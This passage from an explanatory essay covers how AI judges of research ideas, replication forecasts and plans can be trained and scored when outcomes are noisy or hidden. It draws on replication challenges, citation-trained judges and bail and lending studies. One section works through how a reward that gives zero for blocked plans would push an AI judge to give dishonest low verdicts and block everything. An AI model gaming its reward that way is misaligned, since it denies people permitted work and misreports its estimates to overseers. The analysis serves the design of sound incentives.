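Suppose the reference misses 20% of claims that would replicate and wrongly accepts 30% of those that would not, and a forecaster gives a claim an 80% chance of replicating. The true Brier score is 0.04 if the claim would replicate and 0.64 if it would not. The formulas give A = (0.7 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.64) / 0.5 = −0.2 and B = (0.8 × 0.64 − 0.3 × 0.04) / 0.5 = 1.0. If the claim would replicate, the average score is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.04. If it would not, the average is 0.3 × (−0.2) + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.64. Both averages match the true scores, so an honest forecast still has the best expected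 score.

The correction makes individual scores noisier. In this example the two possible scores are 1.2 apart, compared with 0.6 for the true Brier score. In general the gap grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e0 − e1). When the gap doubles, an organiser needs about four times as many questions to tell two forecasters apart. When e0 and e1 add up to 1, the reference contains no information about y and the formula divides by zero.

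The organisers don't know the error rates either, so they estimate them from how often forecasters agree. Two people who are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes will agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of yes-or-no questions. If they are each right 60% of the time, they will agree on 52%. But two people who are each wrong 80% of the time also agree on 68%, so Liu and Chen need outside information about how common true answers are. They also assume that true and false answers are not equally common, which fits replication poorly because about half of claims replicate.

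The method has worked in tests on questions with known answers. Liu and Chen found that surrogate scores ranked people's answers in much the same order as true scores. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) used peer-based scores to decide which forecasters to give more weight, which improved the combined forecasts across 14 datasets.

The monthly prizes somewhat weakened the incentive to forecast honestly, because they went to the top performers in each batch of about ten claims. Even under a proper score, someone who needs to finish first on ten questions may have a better chance with extreme forecasts.

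### When the error rates are wrong or the bias is shared

If the organiser assumes error rates a1 and a0, and the reference returns "yes" with overall probability r, the forecast with the best expected score is (r − a0) / (1 − a0 − a1). With the right error rates, this equals the true chance of replication. Suppose the organiser assumes both error rates are 20%, but the reference actually returns "no" for 20% of true claims and "yes" for 30% of false ones. For a claim with a 10% chance of replicating, r is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35, so the best forecast is (0.35 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 25%. For a claim with a 90% chance, the best forecast is about 92%, so the mistake distorts forecasts most for the claims least likely to replicate.

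The formula could also correct the automatic labels used to train forecasting models. As shown earlier, a resolver that flips 5% of labels teaches a model to give 5.9% to an event whose true chance is 1%. The correction gives (0.059 − 0.05) / 0.9, which is the true 1%. But if the resolver turns only 4% of true "no" answers into "yes" and the developer still assumes 5%, r falls to 4.9% and the best answer becomes zero, so the judge would learn that a rare danger is impossible. A developer would have to check very many labels by hand to measure the error rate that precisely.

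A shared bias is harder to fix because the average error rate can be right while the scores are wrong. Suppose people wrongly believe 50% of the famous findings that fail to replicate but only 10% of the obscure ones, for an average of 30%. Take one famous and one obscure claim, each with a 40% chance of replicating, and suppose again that the reference misses 20% of true claims. A forecaster who knows both chances gets the best expected score by saying 64% for the famous claim and 16% for the obscure one. The correction applies the same error rates to every claim, so it rewards forecasters for matching the crowd's bias.

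People who share a bias also agree more often, and the method treats their agreement as accuracy. This could realistically happen with replication forecasts. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* found that forecasters' average belief was about 10 percentage points above the actual replication rate. Detecting such a bias requires a sample of real outcomes.

### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

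In 2025 the Center for Open Science ran a public competition to predict which studies would replicate. According to the *Predicting Replicability Challenge* page, the organisers provided training data from a curated set of 300 past replication outcomes and added more as the rounds went on. Teams also got the text of each test claim, details of the paper and key statistics such as the p-value. They could use language models or any other automated method, and each team could submit up to three sets of scores. The organisers kept the test outcomes private.

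| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with outcomes | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams whose best set beat a Brier score of 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Share of claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Replication rate, highest-scored fifth minus lowest-scored fifth | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) reports that all ten teams in the first round beat random numbers, but none beat a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25 (lower is better). This was true even though only the best of each team's three sets counted, which gave the teams some help from luck.

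The organisers released the first round's outcomes as training data before the second round, in which every team's best set beat 0.25. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* attributes the gain to better calibration and better separation of claims that replicated from those that did not. The preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2* reports that median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and median accuracy from 51% to 63%. The human groups in SCORE had an AUC of 0.76, though on different claims.

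The 132 new outcome labels, which came from the same programme as the second-round claims, may well have helped, but seven of the 15 teams were new, and the returning teams had time to change their methods and models. The organisers didn't run a version of the second round without the new labels, so the labels' effect can't be separated from those other changes. They also said that automated prediction would need Brier scores consistently below 0.20 to be a viable way of evaluating research.

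Teams did worse in the third round, in the spring of 2026. They scored 46 claims, 41 of which had completed replications, and seven of the 15 teams failed to beat the constant forecast. In *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, the Center for Open Science attributes most of the decline to calibration. Far fewer of the claims with the highest scores replicated than those scores implied.

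One possible reason is that the models had learned the wrong base rate. Replication rates were 52% and 55% in the earlier outcomes and 46% in the new ones. The new claims also came from a different project, on health behaviour. But forecasting 9 points too high on every claim adds only 0.09², or about 0.008, to the Brier score. That could push a model from 0.245 to 0.253, just past the baseline, but it can't explain the several much worse scores the organisers describe. Those models must also have been overconfident about particular claims.

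The drop in the replication rate may also be partly luck. Of the 41 claims, 19 (46%) replicated, and a rate of 55% would have produced 22 or 23. That difference is well within chance, so a team that cut its base rate to 46% for the next batch could be setting it too low.

The change reduced the accuracy of the models' probabilities more than that of their rankings. In the third round, 61% of the highest-scored fifth of claims replicated, compared with 29% of the lowest-scored fifth. A funder could still use such scores to decide which studies to check first, but a reader who treated a score of 90% as a literal probability would often be misled.

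## Judges of research ideas trained on citations and benchmark results

Each replication label requires a new study, so only a few hundred exist. Citations are easy to collect and cover almost every paper, although they take years to build up. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train a model called Scientific Judge, then used that judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas.

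### How Scientific Judge learned from citations

A raw citation count is a poor label because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite far more than others. Tong and colleagues therefore paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, using 2.1 million papers posted up to 2024 on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers. They kept a pair if the more-cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total. A pair with 40 and 30 citations, for example, would be dropped because the lead is only 25% of 40. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

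The judge gets the two papers' titles, abstracts and publication dates, but not the authors' names. It writes out its reasoning and picks the paper it expects to have more citations. The reward is 1 for the right paper and 0 for the wrong one, and GRPO compares eight attempts at each pair. A correct pick gets the same reward whether the judge was 55% or 95% confident, so this reward doesn't teach the judge to give calibrated probabilities.

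Language models often favour whichever option comes first. To allow for this, Tong and colleagues test every pair in both orders and count an answer as correct only if the model picks the right paper both times. Independent random guesses would score 25% under this rule, and a model that always picked the first paper would score zero. The smallest model scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% afterwards, so much of its gain probably came from losing such a habit. The 30-billion-parameter model started much higher:

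| Test for the 30B judge | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main citation test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Papers from September to December 2025 only | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention scores from Altmetric | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations of biology papers | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

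OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with no special training for the task, scored 81.6% on the main test. The judge got 11 more pairs right out of 1,000, a difference that could easily be luck, and GPT-5.4 did better in computer science (87.5% against 83.5%). The test pairs also had wider citation gaps than the training pairs, at least 32 citations and 50%, so accuracy would probably be lower on pairs with closer citation counts.

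The 2025 papers are a better test because they came out after every paper in the training set. The underlying model's release dates from July 2025, so the model can't have memorised anything about the papers from September onwards. The training labels may still leak information about which topics were popular in 2025. The judge's instructions give the date as 10 December 2025, and if the labels date from about then, they include citations that 2024 papers received during 2025.

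### Rewarding new ideas with the judge

Scientific Thinker gets the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up project. It does this eight times, and the judge compares each idea with the other seven. An idea's reward is the share of these comparisons it wins, so one that beats five of the seven gets 0.71. The judge in this stage is a smaller version, with 4 billion parameters, that scored 77.3% on the main test.

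To evaluate the Thinker, Tong and colleagues had the trained and untrained versions each propose an idea for the same paper. Three other language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) then voted on which idea would get more citations. The larger trained Thinker won 81.5% of the votes on 200 papers from the training period and 83.0% on 200 later ones.

These ideas have no real outcomes because no one ran the experiments or published the papers, and Tong and colleagues list the lack of experimental validation as a limitation. They justify trusting the voters by noting that the same panel was right on 84.4% of pairs of real papers. But that accuracy may not carry over to the Thinker's abstracts, which can only predict results, because real abstracts usually report results that researchers obtained. Training also selects for ideas that one language model scores highly, and the voters may share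 that model's mistakes.

The citation labels account for only part of the improvement. When Tong and colleagues used the 4-billion-parameter model as the judge without any citation training, the resulting Thinker still won 73.0% of votes on papers from the training period and 70.5% on later ones. A 50% win rate would mean no improvement, so about 60% to 75% of the gain appeared without citation labels.

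Some evidence suggests that a language model's opinion of a research idea is a poor substitute for the idea's outcome. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had a model propose 200 AI research ideas from literature published before June 2023, then looked for similar papers from the next 30 months. Each idea's score depended on the citations and venue of its most successful match, and ideas with no match scored zero. The 100 ideas from a system that looked up earlier papers averaged 0.297, compared with 0.119 for the 100 written without search. A separate, untrained AI judge rated the two sets almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Within the first set, ideas the judge rated higher for impact tended to have worse outcomes (a correlation of −0.23). The second set showed no significant relationship.

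Jiang tested only one judge, and the scoring gives zero to an original idea that nobody pursued. The idea-writing model's training data ran to December 2023, so it may have included some of the papers that counted as outcomes. Unlike Tong and colleagues, though, Jiang checked the ideas against later events.

A follow-up study, *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), fixes the problem with abstracts by removing the results from each paper's description. It trained a judge to place each idea in one of five citation bands, and the judge chose the right band 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5. The study then used the judge to train an idea generator, and the share of the generator's ideas rated as impactful rose from 30.7% to 51.7%. A model again produced those ratings, so real outcomes are still missing.

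### Popularity, fame and timing

One objection to citation labels is that they depend on how many people work on a topic, who wrote the paper and when it came out. One of Tong and colleagues' examples pairs a July 2025 paper on an optimisation method with a paper from the following week on generating training instructions. The judge correctly picked the first, reasoning that optimisation methods stay relevant for longer. But several of that paper's authors also wrote the technical report on Qwen3, a family of language models, and that connection could bring citations regardless of the method's merits.

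Tong and colleagues tested the objection with two sets of matched pairs. The first had 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer science professor, in the same quarter and subfields. The second had 245 pairs on similar topics, matched by numerically comparing their titles and abstracts. The 4- and 30-billion-parameter models improved by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these sets, compared with 19.2 and 13.0 points on the main test. Fame and topic may therefore explain part of what the judge learned but don't seem to explain all of it.

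The controls leave several differences between papers. Two papers that share a professor can have different co-authors, so a student's project may be compared to a collaboration with a famous laboratory. Papers on similar topics can also differ in publicity or in whether the authors released their code.

A more basic problem is that both controls treat the paper with more citations as the right answer. They show that the judge can predict citations after some effects of fame and topic are removed, but not that better ideas get more citations. The other labels in the table don't resolve this. Altmetric measures attention, and the ICLR pairs compare papers that reviewers rated in the top and bottom tenths, which makes them easy to tell apart. A more direct test would ask the judge to predict which findings replicate or which methods work better in experiments.

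### What a short citation window does to recent papers

Kale and colleagues point out that very recent papers can have low citation counts because few people have had time to cite them. They therefore leave out papers published after 2024, count citations in March 2026 and divide each total by the paper's age. These steps reduce the advantage of older papers, but dividing by age corrects for it fully only if papers gain citations at a steady rate.

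Suppose a paper gets 2 citations in its first year, 10 in its second and 36 in its third. Kale and colleagues' bands would place it in "low" after one year, with an average of 2 citations a year, in "medium" after two, with an average of 6, and in "high" after three, with an average of 16. They balance their sample across publication years, which should stop the judge from learning that newer papers are worse. But the recent papers with high labels are then the ones that gained citations fastest.

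Early citation counts can be misleading even when the papers compared are the same age. Suppose paper A gets 40 citations in its first year and 10 in each later year, while paper B gets 5, then 20, then 40. After one year A leads by 40 to 5, a wide enough gap for even the stricter test set. After three years B leads by 65 to 60. Tong and colleagues define impact as the total citations a paper is expected to receive, with no time limit, so training on the one-year label would reward a judge for wrongly choosing A.

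Their 2025 test papers had only about 7 to 18 months to collect citations. In computer science and physics, the winning paper needed a lead of at least 32 citations by then, so a paper that gained citations slowly could appear in the test only as the losing paper. High accuracy on this test is therefore stronger evidence that a judge can predict early popularity than that it can predict lasting influence. This problem affects training labels for older papers less, but a developer who waits five years for every label trains the judge on what researchers cared about five years ago.

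### Journal decisions as labels

Journals decide whether to accept a paper long before its citations build up. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained judges on those decisions rather than on citations, partly because citations also depend on a journal's prestige and the authors' networks. Experts sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers. The judges predicted an article's tier from a short pitch containing its research question and theory, without its methods, results or authors.

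The best judges, trained on roughly 2,100 to 5,600 articles per field, were right on 55.0% of new articles in public administration and 85.5% in psychology. Random guessing would score 25%. In management, Gong and colleagues gave the same task to 48 journal editors and editorial board members. The experts' most common answer was right on 37 of the 89 pitches where no answers tied for most common (41.6%). The best trained judge was right on 71 of all 120 pitches (59.2%). Editors normally see a paper's methods and results too, so this task did not test how well they do their job.

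The trained judges' confidence levels were also useful. The most confident tenth of their verdicts were right 94.6% of the time on average, so an editor could rely more on those and spend time on the rest. However, the judges need regular retraining. One trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% in management, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. The judge trained on the older articles also put about 50% too many articles in the top tier.

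A judge might do well on this task by learning which topics and phrases suit which journals. Gong and colleagues argue that such surface cues can't be enough because untrained models score close to chance, but a model may not connect those cues with the right tiers until it is trained on examples. When the researchers shortened the pitches, accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2% for GPT-4.1 but from 57.5% to 33.3% for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, which evidently depended heavily on details of the longer text.

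Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a journal's tier is not a measure of merit and that judges trained on it may learn the journals' bias towards incremental work. A journal's tier is known sooner than citation counts, but it is closer to a human rating than to an independent outcome.

### Measured results as labels

Experimental results depend less on people's opinions than citations do. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that the same AI paper had compared, such as two techniques for getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. Each pair had been tested on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the method that did better on most of them. Comparing methods within one paper reduces differences in data and set-up that have nothing to do with the idea.

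Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas and gave it a tool for searching older papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. Accuracy was 77.0%, up from about 51% before training, again counting only answers that were right with the two ideas shown in either order.

Twenty-five researchers also judged 45 pairs of research ideas from language processing, with five people on each pair. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). A gap of seven pairs out of 45 could fairly easily arise by chance. Counting only the best-performing researcher on each topic raises the human score to 27 pairs, but those researchers were chosen after their results were known.

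Published results are biased because authors rarely publish a method that loses to its baselines, so a judge could do well by spotting which of the two methods the paper was promoting. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won, and that adding famous laboratories' names to losing ideas didn't mislead the system. They also had a language model suggest 289 other possible shortcuts. On average, accuracy was 81.3% on pairs where a shortcut pointed to the right answer and 68.5% where it pointed to the wrong one. Shortcuts may explain some of the system's success, but probably not most of it.

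A test on unpublished projects avoids this bias. In an earlier study, researchers had implemented 35 new ideas, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline and removed ties, which left 33 pairs. The system picked the winner in 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Always picking the new idea, or always picking the baseline, could also beat 50% if one side usually won. This is the most relevant test for a judge of new ideas, but it is too small to show that the system works.

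Labels are easier to get from leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark scores. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from the website Papers with Code. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 25% at best before training and 77.1% afterward, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

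That comparison overstates the smaller model's ability because its training and test ideas came from the same years, so it had already learned how similar methods from those years performed. On 705 newer pairs from outside language processing, the best trained version scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. On Wen and colleagues' test pairs, the best version scored 67.5%, nearly ten percentage points below their own system. Leaderboards also compare results from different papers, so one method may beat another because it used a larger model.

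Training judges to write out their reasoning made them much less accurate in two of these studies. Wen and colleagues' system scored 77.0% when it gave only an answer and 48.0% when it learned to reason first. In management, Gong and colleagues' reasoning judge scored 40.3%, compared with at least 55.0% for those trained to answer directly. Mule and colleagues' reasoning judge beat their answer-only judge on the two outside tests (49.1% to 45.7% and 67.5% to 63.4%) but did worse on the main test (about 71% to 77.1%). The reasons it gave were often too superficial to help anyone check its verdicts. For example, it called an idea "more recent" although the descriptions contained no dates. Another of their models stopped writing any reasoning partway through training, and after they penalised short responses, it repeated the same few sentences before answering.

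Unlike citations, some measured results also arrive quickly enough to show whether a judge's advice was good. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used records of more than 2,600 AI experiments, averaging about 66 GPU-hours each. Giving models lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between their predicted rankings and the real ones by 0.27. When the models' predictions guided the choice of experiments over several rounds, the best improvement found was 15.8% larger with those lessons than without them, and 11.6% larger with lessons from other settings.

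## Bail, loans and other decisions that hide outcomes

A laboratory that runs only the experiments its AI judge favours never learns how the others would have turned out. American courts have the same problem with bail. After an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial. If the defendant goes home, the court later sees whether they return. A defendant who stays in jail can't miss the court date, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, so nobody learns what they would have done if released. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. Waiting longer doesn't fill in the missing labels, although it does for late purchases in online advertising.

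Suppose 100 defendants face the same serious charge. The bail judge jails 80 and releases 20, of whom 8 fail to return. A developer who recorded the 80 as having returned would train a model on a failure rate of 8%. Using only the released defendants gives 40%, but that is probably also too low, because bail judges often know things that the records leave out, such as whether a relative came to the hearing and promised to help. If 60% of the jailed defendants would have failed to return, the true rate is 56%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring this private information leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading tests of the model.

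### What lenient bail judges reveal

The best-known study of the problem is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), which used records of more than half a million defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict misconduct from a defendant's age, charges and criminal record. They simulated a court that released the people with the lowest predicted risk. In the most favourable simulations, crime fell by 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or the share in jail fell by 41.9% with no increase in crime. The model was a conventional statistical one and didn't assess anyone's arguments.

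A simulation like this needs outcomes for people whom the model would release but the bail judge jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by relying on the way courts assign cases to bail judges, which is more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) bases a method called contraction on the same fact.

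Suppose a lenient bail judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 fail to return, and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100, of whom 14 fail to return. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and hypothetically jail the 10 that the algorithm ranks as riskiest. If 7 of those 10 actually failed to return, 11 failures remain among the other 80. The algorithm has then matched the strict judge's release rate with three fewer failures. Because the lenient judge released all 90, the calculation uses only observed outcomes.

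Contraction can only add to the people a lenient judge jailed, so it can't test an algorithm that would release any of them. The ten people that judge jailed stay in jail throughout, so some of the algorithm's apparent success may be due to the judge's decisions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls the method a heuristic.

### Later tests of risk scores

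A later paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), measured what happened when bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city overrode an algorithm's recommendations. To account for how people who were detained would have behaved, it compared misconduct among people released by stricter and more lenient bail judges, then extended the trend to estimate misconduct if everyone below a given risk score were released. Compared with following the algorithm at the same release rates, overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The algorithm outperformed 90% of the bail judges. In a survey, the 10% who did better than the algorithm said they put more weight than the others on mental health, substance abuse and money, which the algorithm's data left out.

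A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to the algorithm. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomly chose the cases in which a bail judge saw a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. This design allows an exact comparison even though many outcomes are missing.

Suppose that without the score, bail judges release 80 of 100 defendants, of whom 12 misbehave and 68 don't. With the score, they release 70 of another 100, of whom 8 misbehave and 62 don't. Let h be the number in each hundred who would behave if released. Nobody knows h, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. The judges needlessly detained h − 68 people without the score and h − 62 with it, which is 6 more. They also wrongly released 4 fewer people with the score, so it added two errors per hundred cases, whatever h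 is.

In the trial's interim data on 1,891 cases, showing bail judges the score did not significantly change their error rate. Following the score's recommendations alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the bail judges' decisions did. Replacing the bail judge with a large language model also gave worse results, although that finding dates from 2024 and may not hold for newer models.

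These studies conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they measured how well the algorithm ranked defendants. The Wisconsin comparison also depends on the cut-off for bail, and the tool's cut-off was harsher than the bail judges'. An AI judge could likewise rank plans well but still block too many of them.

A developer could copy the Wisconsin design by randomly choosing which of two AI judges decides on each plan. The developer could then estimate the difference in the judges' error rates without running any plan that both would block. But this only shows which judge is better, and the blocked plans still have no labels to train on.

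The same tool was more lenient than bail judges in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial with 9,855 cases there. In 52.7% of the cases decided without the tool's recommendation, the judge set cash bail but the tool would have recommended release without it. The reverse happened in 5.0%. Where the tool would have recommended release without cash bail, 14.0% of the defendants given cash bail were later rearrested, compared with 9.8% of those released without it. The judges may have identified the riskier people, or cash bail itself may have made rearrest more likely. The rearrest rates alone can't separate these explanations.

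Imai and colleagues also argue that a risk score measures the wrong thing, because it predicts only what happens without an intervention. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of rearrest if released. Bail would cut the first one's risk to 10% and leave the second one's unchanged. They get the same risk score, although bail is useful only for the first. Estimating risk both with and without bail requires knowing what the bail judges knew. That was plausible in Utah, where bail judges worked from paper files that the researchers also obtained.

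### Loans and child-welfare calls

Lenders usually count defaults over a fixed period. A typical rule treats a loan as bad if the borrower falls 90 days behind within the first year or two, so someone who stops paying in the third year still counts as a good borrower. Rejected applicants have no label, and neither do people who turn down the lender's offer, perhaps because a competitor offered a better rate.

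D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes facing this problem as a graduate student advising a microlending company. It was easy to check an AI system's decision to reject a borrower the loan officers had approved, because they had made the loan and recorded whether it was repaid. But when the AI would have approved someone the officers rejected, no loan had been made, so there was no repayment record to check the decision against.

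Suppose such people make up 10 of every 100 applicants. If all 10 would have defaulted, the AI makes 10 more errors on them than the officers did. If all 10 would have repaid, it makes 10 fewer. The records therefore leave a 20-point range for the difference in error rates, and collecting more records of the same kind doesn't narrow it.

Child-welfare screening adds another difficulty, because the agency that uses the predictions also helps produce the labels. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, the tool gives staff a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide whether to investigate. The score is based on the predicted chance that the child will be placed outside the home within two years.

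A county might have two groups of 100 families, with 10 children in each group in enough danger to justify removal. If it investigates 80 families in the first group and 20 in the second, and investigators recognise every case they see, it will remove about 8 children from the first group and 2 from the second. A model trained on these placements will learn that the first group is four times as dangerous. If the county then uses the model to decide where to send investigators, the next set of labels will seem to confirm that difference.

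Hospital injury records would be a more independent label, though they would miss most neglect. An AI judge that chose which software changes get a security review would have the same problem if its labels were the flaws reviewers found.

### Approving some cases at random

To get unbiased labels, a developer has to give every case some chance of approval and record that chance. The developer then weights each outcome by one divided by that chance, a method called inverse-probability weighting. An approved plan that had a 5% chance of approval counts 20 times, because it represents itself and 19 similar plans that never ran.

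An AI judge might block a whole class of plans because it predicts that 30% of them would succeed, when in fact 80% would. If the developer always follows its advice, no outcome will reveal the mistake. If the developer instead approves 5% of 1,000 such plans at random, about 50 will run and about 40 will succeed. The observed success rate of about 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or nearly 6 percentage points, so it is clearly incompatible with 30%.

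The drawback is having to run 50 plans against the judge's advice. In this example, about 10 of them fail, but if the judge had been right, about 35 would have failed.

An error this large could be detected with far fewer plans. Ten random approvals give a standard error of about 13 points, well below the gap of 50. Smaller errors take many more outcomes to detect. If the judge's estimate were 75% and the true rate were 80%, the gap would equal two standard errors at about 256 outcomes. If 5% of blocked plans were approved at random, getting that many outcomes would take more than 5,000 blocked plans.

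The weights matter when a judge learns general patterns from several classes of plan. Suppose the judge also approves all of 1,000 ordinary plans, and 60% of them succeed. The raw data contain about 640 successes in 1,050 outcomes, or 61%. Weighting the 40 successes from the blocked class by 20 gives 1,400 successes in 2,000 plans, which is the true rate of 70%.

Large weights also make the estimate more sensitive to chance. If 57 of the blocked plans happen to run and 46 succeed, and each has a weight of 20, the weighted estimate is 920 successes per 1,000 plans, or 92%. Dividing by the total weight of 1,140 instead of by 1,000 brings the estimate back to 81%. But if each plan had only a 0.1% chance of approval, a single success would count as 1,000, and no adjustment could make up for having only one outcome.

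Weighting is easier with an AI judge than with a human one. D'Amour notes that developers usually know what inputs an AI system had, whereas a person may act on impressions that nobody recorded. If software also makes the random choice, the developer knows the exact chance of approval. Weighting becomes harder again if a person has the final say. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when decision-makers have information beyond the records, researchers may only be able to put bounds on an algorithm's performance.

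Weighting can't correct for kinds of cases that are never approved, because they have no observed outcomes to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that corrections for selection often can't assume every case has a realistic chance of a label, because the experts who predict the outcome also control which cases get labels. One proposed substitute is to record a bad outcome whenever several experts consistently reject the same kind of case. This is reasonable if the experts have independent expertise. But several copies of one AI judge would all reject the 1,000 plans in the example, and the rule would label all of them failures when 800 would have succeeded.

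Random approval may also be unacceptable when a failure could be severe. A lender loses at most roughly what it lent, but a court that released defendants at random could put other people in danger. Few hospitals would run a plan that their AI judge predicted would disable the intensive care unit, even if the judge was probably wrong. Lowering the chance of approval reduces the expected harm, but it also reduces the information gained. If each blocked plan had a one in 10,000 chance of approval, there would be about a 90% chance that none of 1,000 such plans would run. A developer can limit random approvals to plans whose failures would be minor and reversible, but the judge's accuracy on those plans may not carry over to the dangerous ones.

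### Why blocked plans weaken the incentive for honesty

Missing outcomes can also teach an AI judge to give dishonest verdicts. Suppose a developer uses the negative Brier score as the reward, gives zero for plans that never run, and approves any plan with a verdict above 50%. For a plan with an 80% chance of success, the honest verdict receives an average reward of −0.16. A verdict of 10% blocks the plan and receives zero, the highest possible reward, so training would push the judge towards blocking everything. If 5% of blocked plans ran anyway and their scores were multiplied by 20, the 10% verdict would average −0.65, making the honest verdict the better choice.

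Economists studied the same problem in decision markets, where traders predict how each option would turn out and the organiser uses the prices to choose one. Suppose the market puts the chance of success at 78% for plan A and 30% for plan B, but a trader knows the true chances are 80% and 70%. The market pays traders for improving on the Brier score of the previous estimate, but only for the plan the organiser chooses.

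| Trader's report | Plan with the higher price | Expected gain if that plan always runs | Expected gain if the other plan has a 5% chance and payoffs are weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 80%, B 70% (honest) | A | 0.0004 | 0.1604 |
| A 60%, B 70% | B | 0.1600 | 0.1204 |

If the organiser always runs the plan with the higher price, the trader earns 400 times as much by understating A's chances. The organiser then picks the worse plan, and the false report about A never costs the trader anything. If the organiser instead chooses at random and weights the payoffs, the trader earns more by reporting honestly.

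Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) prove in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* that, in general, the organiser must give every option some chance of being chosen to guarantee that honest reports have the best expected payoff. Dividing the payoffs by that chance is then enough. The theorem covers traders who consider only their current trade. The chance can be as small as the organiser likes, but smaller chances require larger payoffs, so a trader might have to risk a very large loss on an unlikely event.

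The SCORE replication markets could give every study the same 5% chance of being repeated because repeating an unpromising study harmed nobody. Liu and colleagues thought future organisers might use the prices to choose which studies to repeat, and warned that traders could then manipulate prices to get their most profitable claims selected.

### When a verdict changes its own outcome

A verdict can also change the outcome later used to grade it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) named this effect. In one of its examples, a bank decides that an applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. That prediction is self-fulfilling, but a prediction can also be self-defeating. If an AI judge warned of a server failure and engineers replaced the faulty part, the server would keep running and the warning would be scored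 as a mistake.

Suppose investors follow an AI judge's verdicts, so that a plan with verdict p has a success chance of 0.2 + 0.6p. A verdict of 80% leads to a success rate of 68%. If the developer retrains the judge on those outcomes, its verdict will be 68%, and the success rate will drop to about 61%. With repeated retraining, the verdict and the success rate both converge to 50%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, because retraining on the resulting outcomes no longer changes the prediction. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if outcomes respond weakly enough to predictions and the loss function meets certain conditions. In this example, the success rate has to change by less than one percentage point for each one-point change in the verdict.

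A stable verdict is accurate, but it may not get the best score. If the stable verdict is 50%, its expected Brier score is 0.25, where lower is better. A verdict of 100% raises the success rate to 80% and scores 0.20. A verdict of 0% lowers the success rate to 20% and also scores 0.20. A judge trained by trial and error to get the best score would therefore move towards an extreme, even though neither extreme matches the success rate it produces. Because both extremes score the same, this training would not favour the one that helps the plan. Grading several verdicts against the same outcome, as GRPO does, should reduce this incentive, because only the published verdict affects that outcome.

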